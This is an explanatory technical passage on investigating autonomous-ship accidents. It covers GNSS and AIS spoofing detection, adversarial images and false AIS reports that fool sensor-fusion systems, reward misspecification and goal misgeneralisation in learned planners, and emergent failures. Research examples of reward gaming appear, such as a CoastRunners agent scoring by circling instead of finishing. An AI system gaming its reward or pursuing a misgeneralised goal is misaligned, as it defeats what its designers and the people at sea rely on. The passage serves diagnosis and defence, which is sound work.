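Many vessels don't store gain or signal strength, but AIS messages show the position that each ship's receiver calculated. Raymaker, Von Brock and colleagues (2026), in *She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore*, searched the AIS messages of more than 367,000 vessels for positions that no ship could have reached. They flagged speeds above 60 knots, positions on land, and positions more than five kilometres from where the ship's earlier movement should have taken it. They counted an episode only if at least 70 per cent of the positions in a 30-minute window failed one of these checks.

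Raymaker and colleagues then looked for episodes that several ships shared, because a broken transponder affects one ship, whereas a powerful transmitter affects every receiver in range. In the Black Sea, ships appeared to sail in near-perfect circles. In the Red Sea, their apparent positions jumped onto straight lines tens of kilometres long. Ships off Gaza appeared together at Queen Alia airport in Jordan. No navigator would believe that position, so Raymaker and colleagues suggest that the interference was aimed at something else and the ships were merely in range.

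A search this coarse can show that an area had interference, but it can't rule out interference on an individual ship. It misses errors under five kilometres, episodes under half an hour and anything that affects a single vessel. It also can't locate the transmitter, because AIS messages include the position the receiver calculated but no data about the signal it received.

### Checking a position without satellites

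For a single vessel, the investigator compares the logged position with instruments that don't depend on GNSS. Inertial sensors measure acceleration and rotation, which a computer can use to calculate movement from a known starting point. They are good at exposing sudden jumps in the logged position, because if the ship had moved 500 metres in a second, they would have recorded a violent acceleration. Slow drift is hard to detect this way because the sensors' own errors accumulate. A constant accelerometer error of 0.01 metres per second squared, about a thousandth of gravity, puts the calculated position out by 18 metres after one minute and 1,800 metres after ten.

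The compass and speed log provide another estimate of position, but the log often measures speed through the water, so an unknown current of one knot adds an error of 31 metres every minute. Slow spoofing can look just like a current. If the false position drifts left at 20 metres a minute, the autopilot steers right to compensate. The logged track stays on the planned line while the vessel leaves it, and the only sign on board may be a small, steady heading correction, the same as for a cross-current of about 0.65 knots. Tide tables and the headings of nearby ships can show whether there was such a current.

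Radar ranges and bearings to charted buoys or a coastline don't have this problem. Depth can help too. If the echo sounder measured 40 metres where the chart, corrected for tide, gives 12, the vessel probably wasn't at its logged position. But on a flat seabed the depth would be much the same at the true and false positions, and an old chart may be wrong.

### How large a disagreement matters

Two sound instruments never agree exactly, so the investigator needs a way to decide when they disagree too much. Like the formula NavEYE uses to match AIS reports with radar objects, the normalised residual test counts each difference in units of its expected error, or standard deviation σ, but it leaves out the square root:

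score = (east difference/σ)² + (north difference/σ)²

Suppose the motor boat's AIS position is 60 metres east of its radar position, and σ is 15 metres in each direction. The score is (60/15)², or 16. If both instruments are sound and their errors follow a bell curve, 99 per cent of scores in two dimensions fall below −2 ln(0.01), which is 9.21. A score of 16 or more would happen by chance about once in 3,000 comparisons. A 20-metre drift scores 1.8 and passes, and sound instruments score higher than that about 40 per cent of the time.

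The σ of 15 metres has to cover the errors of both instruments. Errors of 10 metres in the AIS position and 11 in the radar position combine to √(10² + 11²), or about 15. If a designer sets σ at 30 metres to avoid nuisance alarms, a 60-metre disagreement scores only 4, which is below the limit of 9.21 and raises no alarm. That limit also produces about 36 false alarms an hour at one comparison a second, so, as with out-of-distribution scores, only a persistent high score is good evidence. But a misaligned radar can produce the same persistent residual as a false AIS report.

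In the false-AIS version of the invented collision, assume the planner again acts on a predicted miss below 165 metres. To keep the predicted miss above that limit, the false report has to place the boat about 200 metres behind its true position. Sixty seconds before impact, with σ at 15 metres, that offset scores nearly 180. The investigator should easily detect it, and then has to ask why the vessel's tracker accepted the report. At three nautical miles, a one-degree bearing error displaces the boat by 97 metres. A tracker that allows that much error in every direction gives the false report a score of about 4 and matches it to the radar echo. If the tracker never retested the match as the boat approached, the false report stayed in the track. The investigator would then have two findings, that the report was false and that the tracker failed to recheck it.

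### Adding up small errors

An investigator can detect a false position that is consistently 20 metres out by averaging several comparisons, because this reduces the random errors but not the false offset. If the random errors are independent, the score for an average of n comparisons is n times the single score. Six comparisons raise 1.8 to about 10.7, which is over the limit. Real errors often persist from one radar sweep to the next, so the investigator usually needs more than six. Averaging also magnifies the effect of a constant calibration error on the score, so the investigator should measure that error on a stretch of the voyage without suspected interference.

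In *Cyber-resilience for marine navigation by information fusion and change detection*, Dagdilelis, Blanke and colleagues (2022) used accumulated evidence to detect slow spoofing. They recorded radar and GNSS data on a vessel in the South Funen Archipelago in Denmark. Their program moved and rotated the coastline in each radar scan until it fitted the chart, which gave a position without satellites. The difference between this and the GNSS position had a standard deviation of 61 metres. Matching radar echoes to charted buoys cut that to 21 metres, but buoys weren't always in view, so the detector used only the coastline.

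No fixed limit suited the whole voyage, because the fit varied with the shape of the coast and the accuracy of the chart. The detector therefore compared the disagreements from two stretches of the voyage, one 9 minutes long and the other 18, with a 10-minute gap between them. It fitted a probability distribution to each and calculated

g = Σ ln[p₁(r)/p₀(r)]

Here r is each disagreement in the stretch under test, p₁ is the distribution fitted to that stretch, and p₀ is the one fitted to the comparison stretch. A single disagreement may add little to g, but a run of them that fits p₁ better than p₀ raises g above the alarm limit.

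Dagdilelis and colleagues then simulated an attack by adding a sideways error, which grew by 20 metres a minute, to the real GNSS data. In their main example, a detector that assumed a bell curve took 9 minutes to raise the alarm. One that estimated the distribution from the data took 5.8 minutes, by which time the position was off by 116 metres, less than twice the normal scatter.

These times may be optimistic, because the detector's settings were chosen to minimise detection times in 1,000 simulated attacks, all on recorded data from the sea trials. The alarm limit was set for one false alarm a year, or one in about 6.4 million measurements, but a full day of sailing provides only about 17,000. The method also needs land within radar range, so it wouldn't have worked in the invented collision, which happened in open water.

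An investigator has an easier task than the detector because they can take their time, use data from the whole voyage, including the hours after the accident, and examine each false alarm. Jamming is even easier to find with this method. If the receiver keeps repeating its last position, the disagreement grows at the vessel's speed, which is 370 metres a minute at 12 knots.

### False AIS reports

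If the boat's AIS report was false, a chart plotter with its own GNSS receiver can help the investigator find the source of the error. If the plotter recorded the same false position, false satellite signals probably reached both receivers. If it recorded the correct position, the AIS set may have been faulty, or someone else may have transmitted under the boat's identity number. Two transmitters sharing a number usually produce a track that jumps back and forth between two places.

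Ships can look suspect for innocent reasons. Hamburg had the highest share of suspect ships, 0.8 per cent, among the 22 busy ports that Raymaker and colleagues checked. They traced this to several ships using the same number.

Some crews also falsify their own positions. *Hyperion*, a tanker under sanctions for carrying Russian oil, appeared inland near Vladivostok while other ships on the same route reported normal positions. Raymaker and colleagues concluded that *Hyperion* was probably hiding its movements. They think such ships falsify positions because switching AIS off would alert insurers and ports. A false position from a single vessel is therefore poor evidence of an outside attack when nearby vessels report normal positions.

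### Images altered to mislead a classifier

An adversarial image is one that somebody has altered to make a neural network give the wrong answer. The alteration may be a perturbation, which is a faint change across the whole image that a person wouldn't notice, or a patch, which is a conspicuous pattern on or near an object. Adding a perturbation generally requires access to the data between the camera and the network, so the investigator should compare the image the camera recorded with the image the network received. A patch is a physical object, so the investigator can look for it on the hull.

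A patch is unlikely in the invented collision because the boat appeared so small in the image. At 300 seconds before impact, when the network was already classifying the boat as a buoy, the boat was about four pixels wide, and a one-metre patch on its side would have been less than one pixel wide. Even at 60 seconds, the patch would have been only about three pixels wide.

The investigator can take a clean version of the frame and add random noise as strong as the suspected perturbation. If a thousand random versions keep the right label and the recorded frame gets the wrong one, it looks as though somebody designed the change. Small changes to the image also often stop a perturbation from working, but they usually don't correct an ordinary misperception. *Preventing Adversarial AI Attacks Against Autonomous Situational Awareness* (Walter, Barrett and Tam, 2025) lists JPEG compression among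 the established defences because it can remove small perturbations. Compressed video is therefore poor evidence, since saving the frame may have erased the alteration. If the network labelled a boat as a buoy during the voyage but labels it correctly in the compressed recording, the investigator can't tell whether compression removed an attack or changed a borderline image.

Walter, Barrett and Tam tested whether a system that combines several sources can resist such attacks. They built one for people who control a vessel from a remote operations centre. It cross-checks its sources and gives each contact a confidence score that takes possible attacks into account. They attacked the system in sea trials and in a quantitative comparison with single-input models and existing defences.

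The researchers measured the results by loss, which in machine learning means how far the output is from the right answer. The system reduced the loss from successful patch and spoofing attacks by up to 100 per cent, but it reduced the loss from successful perturbation attacks on several inputs at once by only up to 35 per cent. These are best cases, so they don't show how well the system resists a typical attack. The sea trials also gave notably different results from laboratory research, so an investigator who fools the network on a desktop computer hasn't shown that the same attack would have worked on the water.

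Their tests of a basic fusion system are more useful for investigating a collision. They fooled it by sending false AIS messages that matched the position of a small real object, such as a buoy. The radar and camera both detected the object, which seemed to support the false report. Detections from several sensors can confirm that an object exists without confirming what it is, so the investigator should check position, size, speed and label separately.

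### The disruption off Los Angeles

On 29 January 2026, between 11 pm and midnight, seven ships approaching Long Beach reported GPS outages to the traffic service ashore. In *GPS Interference Off California Offers Warning for Global Shipping*, Haley and Goward (2026) found position jumps in the AIS reports of at least seven vessels. One container ship's reported speed briefly exceeded 100 knots, and another vessel's AIS went silent for nearly an hour. Aircraft reported similar problems, and fixed reference stations ashore recorded abnormal signal strength on two GPS frequencies.

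This is very good evidence of interference, because ships, aircraft and ground stations are unlikely to all develop faults in the same hour. It is less clear whether the interference was spoofing. Haley and Goward describe the jumps as consistent with spoofing, but a jammed receiver can also produce wildly wrong positions. The largest jumps lasted only a few minutes, so the 30-minute filter in the global AIS search would probably have missed them.

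Visibility was good during the interference, and all the affected vessels reached port safely. The minutes of the local harbour safety committee record that officials identified "a GPS testing event as the likely cause". Haley and Goward think it was a particular test at the Point Mugu Sea Range, but acknowledge that the data can't confirm this. Even if they are right, a planned test isn't evidence that anyone meant to mislead ships. The U.S. Coast Guard publishes a monthly schedule of GPS tests, which an investigator should check before looking for an attacker.

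### The grounding of *MSC Antonia*

On 10 May 2025 the container ship *MSC Antonia* ran aground near the Eliza Shoals, off Jeddah, on a voyage from Sudan. Inside GNSS's *MSC Antonia Grounding in the Red Sea Attributed to Suspected GNSS Spoofing* reports that several ship-tracking companies suspected interference, although the ship's operator, MSC, had not confirmed it. According to Maritime Risk International's *Spoofing grounding* (2025), the ship's AIS data contained large jumps and at one point placed it about 80 kilometres inland.

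Raymaker and colleagues later found independent support for this. In January 2025, months before the grounding, the reported position of the bulk carrier *Charmous* had jumped onto a false straight line near Port Sudan, and the positions of at least 11 other vessels nearby were displaced in the same way at overlapping times. The false tracks followed the same latitude as *MSC Antonia*'s to the fifth decimal place of a degree, or about one metre. A fault aboard *MSC Antonia* wouldn't explain that match.

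The evidence that the false position caused the grounding is weaker. *Pole Star Confirms GPS Interference Caused MSC ANTONIA Grounding* (Schuler, 2025) reports that one tracking company reached that conclusion from the available data. The company called the interference jamming but described fake signals, which are spoofing. AIS data can show that the receiver was wrong, but not what the crew did with its position. A position 80 kilometres inland would probably have warned them, whereas a smooth false track over water could have misled them. An investigator would need the ship's voyage data recorder to determine which happened.

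No official report on the grounding appears to be public, but there may be an unpublished investigation. The ship sailed under the Liberian flag, and according to the Liberian Registry's *maritime investigations*, the registry investigates casualties when doing so may help show which regulatory changes are desirable. For now, the evidence of spoofing is strong. It is plausible but unproven that spoofing contributed to the grounding, and the public evidence doesn't identify who sent the signals or what they intended.

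### How plausible interference is beforehand

Interference is rare for most ships but common in a few areas. In a global study published in September 2026, Raymaker and colleagues found sustained abnormal positions on 2,663 vessels, about 0.7 per cent of the total, including some with faulty transmitters. The median episode lasted 40 minutes. They identified 31 areas with recurring trouble and found strong evidence of spoofing in 22 of them. Outside sources confirmed it in 13 of those 22. The data cover late November 2024 to early February 2025, so they don't measure conditions in 2026.

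The differences between areas matter more than the global average. In the Black Sea, 902 vessels met the strict test and 2,297 had at least one impossible position. In the 22 busy ports, the median share of suspect vessels was below 0.1 per cent. The figures are out of date for the Persian Gulf, where Raymaker and colleagues note that the 2026 Iran war caused widespread interference.

Suppose the investigator finds a position jump of a kind that spoofing produces 90 per cent of the time and ordinary faults produce 1 per cent of the time. If the chance of spoofing was 1 in 1,000 before anyone looked at the log, as it might be off a quiet coast, the jump raises it to about 8 per cent. If it was 1 in 5, as it might be in a known trouble spot, the jump raises it to about 96 per cent. These starting figures are illustrative, because the study counts affected ships over about ten weeks and doesn't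 give the risk in a particular hour.

### What an absence of traces proves

Finding no sign of spoofing in a vessel's records is strong evidence against it only if the records would probably have revealed an attack. If the chance of spoofing was 20 per cent before the records were checked and they would have revealed 90 per cent of attacks, finding nothing lowers the chance to about 2 per cent. If they would have revealed only 10 per cent of attacks, the chance falls only to about 18 per cent. A vessel that stored its calculated position but not receiver gain, signal strength or clock error is closer to the second case, especially if it was far from land and other ships.

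The investigator can measure a test's sensitivity by adding errors of different sizes to the recorded data, as Dagdilelis and colleagues did, and counting how many the test detects. This also shows whether an undetected error could have mattered. In the invented collision, a 20-metre error in the boat's AIS position might go undetected, but it would change the predicted miss distance by only about 17 metres, far less than the planner's 165-metre limit. If the boat's AIS and radar positions agreed to within 20 metres throughout the last few minutes, the investigator can rule out a false AIS position as the cause of the late turn without proving that the AIS report was completely accurate.

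## Testing for flawed objectives in the planner

Once the investigator has ruled out a poor image, a wrong label and a false position, they should examine the planner, which may have received the boat's true position, course and type throughout the approach and still kept the vessel on the same course. The investigator should first check that nobody had switched off collision avoidance, and then find out how the planner compared holding course with turning.

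### How planners choose an action

An optimising planner calculates a penalty for each possible action and picks the action with the lowest one. One common type, model predictive control (MPC), simulates many sequences of rudder and engine orders over the next few minutes. It adds up the penalties for each sequence, such as those for collision risk and distance off the route, then carries out the first step of the sequence with the lowest total and starts again with fresh data.

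Reinforcement learning does most of this work before the vessel sails, by trial and error in a simulator. Each step earns a reward, which is a number that measures how good the step was, and training adjusts a neural network to increase the total

R = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where γ is the discount factor. The trained network is called a policy, because it gives an action for every situation. Yoshioka and Hashimoto used a discount factor of 0.98 per five-second step, so a penalty 60 seconds away keeps about 78 per cent of its weight, far more than at the factor of 0.7 in the earlier example.

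The finished policy doesn't use the reward, so the vessel may not hold a copy. The investigator has to ask the supplier for the reward, the discount factor, the length of each time step and the conditions that ended a training run. Even researchers often leave these out. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) examined ten papers on self-driving cars in detail and found only one that described all four thoroughly. A reward is a cost with the opposite sign, so the paper's criticisms also apply to optimising planners.

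### Turning the collision rules into numbers

To build Rule 16 into the planner, the designer has to express "early" and "substantial" as costs or rewards. Zhang and colleagues note that "safe distance" and "shall give way" also lack standard numerical definitions. They describe one attempt to define these terms with fuzzy logic, which grades how true a statement is from 0 to 1. The system combines grades for distance, relative speed and manoeuvrability into advice such as "slightly adjust" or "strongly avoid". People can read this advice, but a designer still has to define the range that counts as "slightly".

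Most work that combines ship control with navigation puts the rules into the reward, according to *Sim2Sea* (2026). In *Risk-based implementation of COLREGs for autonomous surface vehicles using deep reinforcement learning* (2021), each nearby ship has a collision risk index, and a scaling factor sets how much weight that risk gets relative to following the path. *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning* (2025) describes a reward with seven parts. Four give constant feedback on progress, steering effort, heading and speed. The other three apply only when the vessel breaks a rule, reaches its goal or enters a protected zone. Judging whether a vessel obeyed the rules requires a record of the whole encounter, but the rules are hard to learn from a single verdict at the end, so this design checks compliance repeatedly during the encounter, after a short delay.

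A planner's reward can easily undermine the requirement to act early. The reward in *Spatial-temporal recurrent reinforcement learning for autonomous ships* (2022) includes a comfort term that penalises steering when the risk of collision is small or absent. This discourages needless weaving, but a comfort term that is too large could also delay an early turn, which often happens while the risk still looks small.

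A reward can also favour turns that are too small. Yoshioka and Hashimoto's formula deducts about 0.0036 points per step when the ship points 10 degrees away from the waypoint, and about 0.040 when it points 40 degrees away. The ship has to hold the smaller turn 3.7 times as long to move the same distance sideways, but it still loses only a third as many points in total. If both turns keep other ships out of the exclusive zone, the reward favours the smaller one. Rule 8 requires a turn large enough for the other ship to notice, but nothing in the formula rewards this.

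Krasowski and Althoff (2024), in *Provable Traffic Rule Compliance in Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Open Sea*, argue that cost functions and similar indirect methods usually fail to capture the timing requirements in maritime traffic rules. They wrote the rules in temporal logic, which can express conditions such as "hold this course until the other vessel is clear", and their software allowed the learned policy to choose only actions that complied. In simulated encounters, the policy always followed the formalised rules and never collided. Policies without this filter, including those whose reward functions included the rules, frequently broke the rules and collided even after training.

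The guarantee depends on perfect measurements of the other vessel and covers only encounters between two vessels. With three, the rules can require one vessel to hold its course for the second and turn for the third.

### Published rewards and their failures

In *COLREG-Compliant Collision Avoidance for Unmanned Surface Vehicle using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Meyer, Rasheed and colleagues (2020) trained a simulated model ship, 1.255 metres long, to follow a path through traffic. A collision scored −10,000. Every other step scored

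λ × path reward + avoidance penalty + constant penalty

where λ falls when another ship is close, so that the path matters less. The researchers needed several terms because a reward for staying near the path would have taught the ship to reach the path and stop. They therefore also rewarded movement along it, and used the constant penalty to encourage the ship to finish in a reasonable time. They chose the values by intuition and adjusted them after watching tests.

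The trained ship turned to starboard in head-on encounters and passed behind crossing ships when it could do so with a reasonable manoeuvre. When the other ship approached from an angle of more than 45 degrees, the trained ship crossed ahead of it, although with a good margin. The trained ship also tended to get lost after meeting traffic in narrow waters among islands, probably because its training included no similar situations.

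In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) mention a more extreme case from the boat-racing game *CoastRunners*. The trained agent got a high score by crashing round in circles instead of finishing the course.

*A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a reward that penalises only collisions scores a near miss the same as a safe trip, and a minor bump the same as hitting pedestrians at high speed.

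Knox and colleagues tested published rewards for self-driving cars by comparing the scores for a car that crashes halfway to its destination and a car that never leaves its parking space. Of the nine rewards they could calculate, seven gave the crash a higher score. They then worked out how often a car could crash before staying parked would score higher than driving. For all nine rewards, that crash rate was at least as high as their rough estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old driver in the United States.

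These were research designs, and one was for a racing game. A heavy collision penalty can also teach a planner that still drives badly never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a light penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves. An investigator should ask whether the supplier ever raised the penalty to its true value.

Further training may not reduce collisions. *JaxNaviSim* (2026) reports tests of ship-navigation policies in four anchorage regions. Two methods of improving a basic policy raised the share of runs that reached the goal by 1.7 to 8.1 percentage points, but collision rates stayed within 1.4 points of the original. In one region, the method that reached the goal most often did so in 96.7 per cent of runs but had a collision rate of 20.5 per cent. Adding a different component to the basic policy cut the collision rate to between 1.1 and 3.4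 per cent across the four regions, so most collisions were avoidable. A supplier's figures for completed voyages are therefore poor evidence that a planner avoids collisions.

### One late turn, two explanations

Suppose the invented vessel has an optimising planner with this cost function:

cost = 10,000 × probability of collision + extra distance in metres

Sixty seconds before impact, the planner estimates a collision probability of 0.02 if the vessel holds its course. Turning reduces this to 0.001 but adds 400 metres to the route. The planner's objective assigns a penalty of 10,000 to a collision and 1 to each extra metre, so the expected penalty is 200 for holding and 10 + 400 = 410 for turning, and the planner holds.

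The planner has an accurate track and the CPA is zero, yet it gives the collision a probability of only 2 per cent. This is because the probability depends on both the boat's present movement, which the track shows, and a prediction of what the boat will do next. This planner assumes that nearly all small boats will get out of the way of a 60-metre vessel.

The planner would have turned if the collision cost had been more than about 21,050, the point at which 0.02 × cost equals 0.001 × cost + 400. It would also have turned if it had estimated the probability of collision on the held course at more than 0.041, because 10,000 × 0.041 = 410. The investigator can therefore explain the decision exactly by blaming either the objective, which gave a collision too little weight, or the belief, which made a collision seem too unlikely.

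Checking each figure separately is more informative. A collision cost of 10,000 makes a collision equivalent to ten kilometres of extra sailing. If 400 metres costs the owner £2 in fuel and time, that is equivalent to £50 per collision. Knox and colleagues propose using money as the unit for rewards, which would make this error obvious. They also recommend calculating the risk at which two choices score equally under a reward function. Here it is 4.1 per cent, so the planner would choose a route with a 1-in-24 chance of collision to save 400 metres. An investigator can reject that setting without knowing the true probability of a collision.

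The investigator needs recordings of similar encounters to check the belief. If 98 per cent of small boats turned away when a larger vessel held its course, 0.02 was a reasonable estimate and this boat was one of the exceptions. If only 60 per cent turned away, the estimate should have been about 0.4. The planner would then have assigned holding course a cost of 4,000, and it would have turned without any change to its weights.

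Even if the estimate of 2 per cent was accurate, Rule 15 still required the vessel to give way. The planner's decision depended on the boat giving way instead, and its cost function had no term for the vessel's duty. A penalty of more than 210 units for failing to give way would have changed the decision.

### What behaviour can't reveal

Armstrong and Mindermann proved a more general version of this problem. They describe an agent's behaviour, or policy π, as the result of a reward function R and a planner p:

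π = p(R)

In their terms, the planner includes everything that turns goals into actions, including false beliefs and poor reasoning. They show that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function. The late turn could come from a reward for keeping the boat safe and a planner that underestimates the danger. It could also come from a planner that ignores the reward, or even from a reward for collisions and a planner that always picks the lowest-scoring action.

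To solve this problem, an observer has to assume something they can't infer from the vessel's behaviour, such as that the agent is reasonably competent. Watching the vessel in more encounters isn't enough, and neither is choosing the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann show that some absurd combinations of reward and planner are among the simplest, and that reversing both adds almost no complexity.

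The proof concerns people observed from outside. An investigator with the right records can learn more, because an optimising planner's weights are in its configuration and its estimated probabilities may be in the log. A trained policy is harder to examine because, although the supplier can provide the reward used in training, the network may have learned to pursue something else.

### Rescoring the plans and changing the weights

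For an optimising planner, the investigator starts by recalculating the cost of each logged plan. If the figures match the log and the planner chose the cheapest plan, it followed its settings. The investigator can then change one figure at a time:

| Change | Cost of holding | Cost of turning | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 410 | Hold |
| Collision cost of 25,000 | 500 | 425 | Turn |
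| Estimated probability of 0.4 on the held course | 4,000 | 410 | Turn |
| Extra distance costs 0.4 units a metre | 200 | 170 | Turn |
| Penalty of 300 for failing to give way | 500 | 410 | Turn |

All four changes lead to a turn, so, as with the replays, the investigator still has to compare the weights with the design documents and the probability with real encounters. Finding the exact point at which the decision changes is also useful. If a collision cost of 10,100 had been enough, the two plans would have been almost tied, and a small error in the estimated probability could have changed which one the planner chose.

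The investigator should also rerun the planner with the boat's true position, speed and type, taken from the outside timeline. If the planner already had these right, it should hold its course again, which confirms that the fault wasn't in the tracks or labels. The rerun must not include the boat's later movements, which nobody knew at the time. If the input shows the boat holding its course for another minute, the planner gives the collision a probability near 1 and turns immediately.

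A bad weight may result from how the supplier chose the weights. Eight research teams described their methods to Knox and colleagues, and all eight had adjusted the reward by trial and error until the car drove satisfactorily. Weights chosen this way may suit only the test conditions. If the supplier tuned the vessel's planner in a harbour full of large ships, nobody may have noticed how it treated small boats.

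### Probing a trained policy

A trained policy leaves no rejected plans to rescore, but the investigator can run it through pairs of simulated encounters that differ in only one respect. For example, the investigator can repeat the accident with the waypoint moved to starboard, so that turning also brings the vessel closer to its route. If the vessel now turns at 90 seconds, the reward for following the route probably delayed the turn in the accident. Some policies, including the one Meyer and colleagues trained, draw each action at random from a range, so the investigator needs to run each encounter many times.

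Investigators can also test the supplier's reward. Knox and colleagues recommend taking a recorded run with the unwanted behaviour, changing it just enough to remove that behaviour, and scoring both versions. If the recorded late turn scores higher than the edited early one, the objective is misspecified. If the early turn scores higher, the reward was right about this encounter and the policy failed to learn to turn early.

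That failure may be a lack of ability; a policy in unfamiliar waters might steer erratically and avoid nothing. It may also be goal misgeneralisation, in which a policy remains capable in new situations but pursues the wrong goal. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes an agent trained to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent could still get through the level but went to the wrong place. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) applies the term only when the policy is capable of achieving the intended goal but its behaviour fits a different one.

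Suppose a vessel's policy receives the length of each nearby ship, and every ship that crossed from starboard in training was longer than 50 metres. Giving way to ships from starboard and giving way to long ships would have earned the same reward. At sea, the vessel avoids tankers skilfully but fails to give way to a six-metre motor boat crossing from starboard. Testing the policy in encounters that differ only in the other vessel's length would expose the mistake.

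The repair depends on whether the planner lacked ability or pursued a wrong goal. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) explains that a planner with a better model of the world will probably make fewer mistakes from lack of ability, but may pursue a wrong goal more effectively. More accurate predictions of the motor boat's movements wouldn't make this vessel give way to it.

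### When the search stops too soon

An optimising planner can have the right objective and still miss the best plan. Meyer and colleagues list excessive computation time among the drawbacks of existing methods. Suppose a planner checks small course changes before large ones, and another program slows the computer so much that time runs out at 15 degrees. The planner then holds course without ever scoring a 40-degree turn. The log should therefore record when the search stopped and how many plans the planner had scored. If a rerun with more time finds a turn that scores better, the time limit contributed to the late decision.

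Extra time doesn't help if the search gets stuck in a local minimum, a plan with a lower cost than its neighbours but not the lowest overall. With a collision cost of 25,000, holding course costs 500 and the 40-degree turn costs 425. Suppose a 10-degree turn adds 60 metres and reduces the collision probability only to 0.019. Its cost is 475 + 60 = 535. A search that starts from the present course and accepts only improvements rejects the small turn and keeps the present course. The investigator can check for this by starting the search from several headings.

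### Can a policy explain itself?

Yoshioka and Hashimoto developed two ways to explain why their policy turned the ship. The first compares the critic network's scores for the chosen rudder angle with its scores for going straight. The network gives separate scores for following the route and avoiding other ships. In one simulated encounter, the ship turned right at 600 seconds and its avoidance score rose. When it turned left at 750 seconds, its route score rose and its avoidance score fell, which they interpreted as a return to the route despite some extra danger.

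The second method adds an attention mechanism, which gives each nearby ship a share of the influence over the decision. The shares always add up to 1, so an overtaking ship received nearly all the attention even after the danger had passed. Yoshioka and Hashimoto therefore multiply each share by the critic's danger score for that ship.

Both methods give explanations that look sensible, but the explanations can differ. When Yoshioka and Hashimoto applied the methods to the same encounter, the results were similar at about 600 seconds but followed different trends between 200 and 500 seconds. In the invented collision, a disagreement of that length would cover the whole approach. Yoshioka and Hashimoto acknowledge that the first method may not match the policy's real intentions, and say that further evaluation needs experts. However, experienced seafarers can judge only whether an explanation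 is plausible, not whether it is correct.

The investigator can test the explanation by changing the encounter. Suppose the explanation is that the vessel held its course because of a ship on its port side. The investigator can move that ship further away and run the policy again. If the rudder angle stays the same at every step, that ship probably wasn't the reason. If the vessel now turns early, the ship did affect the decision, though the explanation may still be wrong about how.

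For an optimising planner, the list of costs is better evidence, because the planner used those figures to choose. It can still be hard to predict from the weights what the vessel will do. Krasowski, Schärdinger and colleagues (2025), in *Intelligent Sailing Model for Open Sea Navigation*, point out that cost functions don't explicitly specify the vessel's path. Their model, designed for simulating traffic, identifies the rule that applies, sets waypoints to comply with it and uses a separate controller to follow them. When every vessel in the simulated traffic used this model, none collided and about 97 per cent reached their goals.

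If an autonomous vessel worked this way, its log could show which rule the vessel was applying and where it planned to go. Suppose that, 90 seconds before impact, the log showed a duty to give way and a new waypoint to starboard. The investigator could then stop looking for a flawed objective and find out why the controller didn't follow the plan.

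## Testing for emergent behaviour between components and between vessels

A controller that doesn't follow the plan may be broken, or it may be working as specified. For example, its specification may require it to hold each waypoint for 20 seconds before accepting a new one. If every component worked as specified, the investigator has to consider emergent behaviour, in which the harm comes from an interaction between components or between vessels.

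### Three things to show

Before calling a failure emergent, the investigator should show that each part met its specification, that removing the interaction prevents the harm, and that restoring it brings the harm back.

In the jumping-track version of the invented collision, each jump restarts the planner's ten-second wait. If the radar echo fades or returns every eight seconds until 35 seconds before impact, the planner orders its turn only 25 seconds before impact.

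The investigator first runs the tracker and the planner separately on their recorded inputs. Suppose the specification allows a course error of 20 degrees for two seconds after the tracker loses a source. Jumps of 15 degrees in the log would be within that limit, but jumps of 30 degrees would mean that the tracker was faulty and the failure wasn't emergent, even though the planner's wait made it worse.

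Next, the investigator replays the encounter with a program that smooths the track before it reaches the planner. The vessel now turns at 90 seconds and clears the boat by 228 metres. The investigator then removes the smoothing program and checks that the collision returns, because replays can vary from run to run and the program may have changed something else, such as the timing of messages. The investigator can also insert a program that delays the track by the same amount without smoothing it. If that also prevents the collision, the delay may have been responsible and the jumps in the track may not matter.

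With a wait of seven seconds instead of ten, the planner would have turned more than a minute before impact. The accident therefore depended on how one supplier's setting compared with the timing of the waves that day. A review of either supplier's software alone would probably have found nothing wrong.

Ruling out every other cause on the list does not show that an accident was emergent, because a loose connector, an unrecorded software update or a missing tracker log could also leave it unexplained. To report emergence as the cause, the investigator has to name the parts and describe what passed between them, so that somebody else can remove the interaction and see whether the finding is wrong. If the investigator can't do this, the report should say that the cause is undetermined. Suppliers may prefer the word "emergent" because it implies that none of their products was faulty, but the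 investigator can't show that a component met its specification if it has no written one.

### Interactions inside one vessel

Modules can pass on stale data. Suppose the tracker keeps repeating the boat's last AIS position when no new report arrives, and the planner treats every position as current. The position would have to be about 49 seconds old to raise the predicted miss distance above the planner's 165-metre limit, so a lag of a second or two between modules can't explain the late turn. A lost AIS report might explain it, because AIS sets on small boats often transmit only every 30 seconds, so one missing report can leave the position nearly a minute old.

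One module can also cause another to discard its earlier data, much as each new label in the Tempe crash erased the woman's earlier positions. On a vessel, the camera network and the tracker may come from different suppliers. The tracker may start a new track each time the camera network relabels an object, on the reasonable assumption that a buoy can't become a boat. In the log, the track's identity number then keeps changing while the radar echo continues unbroken.

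Modules may also have conflicting records of which one is in control. If the remote operations centre hands control back to the vessel and the link drops the message, each one's log will show the other in control, and neither will steer.

### The 2025 US Navy tests

On 23 June 2025, an uncrewed boat under tow capsized a support boat in the Channel Islands Harbor Marina in California, throwing its captain into the water. Confusion about control seems to have played a part. DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat* quotes a Navy spokesperson as saying that a preliminary investigation found an "inadvertent command" had turned the engine on. The Navy did not answer when asked whether the command came from a person or a technical malfunction.

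Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, excerpted in Isegoria's blog post *The autonomy software wasn’t supposed to be enabled* (2026), gives a fuller account. According to Manson, an operator on the dock had mistakenly sent a message that disabled the lock on the boat's autonomy mode. In that mode, the boat had to stay at least 80 metres from every other object. It was still tied to the towboat, so if the line was shorter than 80 metres, the boat could not follow the rule. This may explain why it sped up, slowed down and swung from side to side. The captain could not take control of it. Afterwards, the boats got a physical button to block accidental commands and a more prominent display of their current mode.

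If this account is right, the accident wasn't strictly emergent, because the operator didn't follow the procedure. But the mistake became dangerous through the interaction between the tow line and a rule that is sensible in open water. Whoever wrote the rule had presumably assumed that nobody would switch autonomy on under tow.

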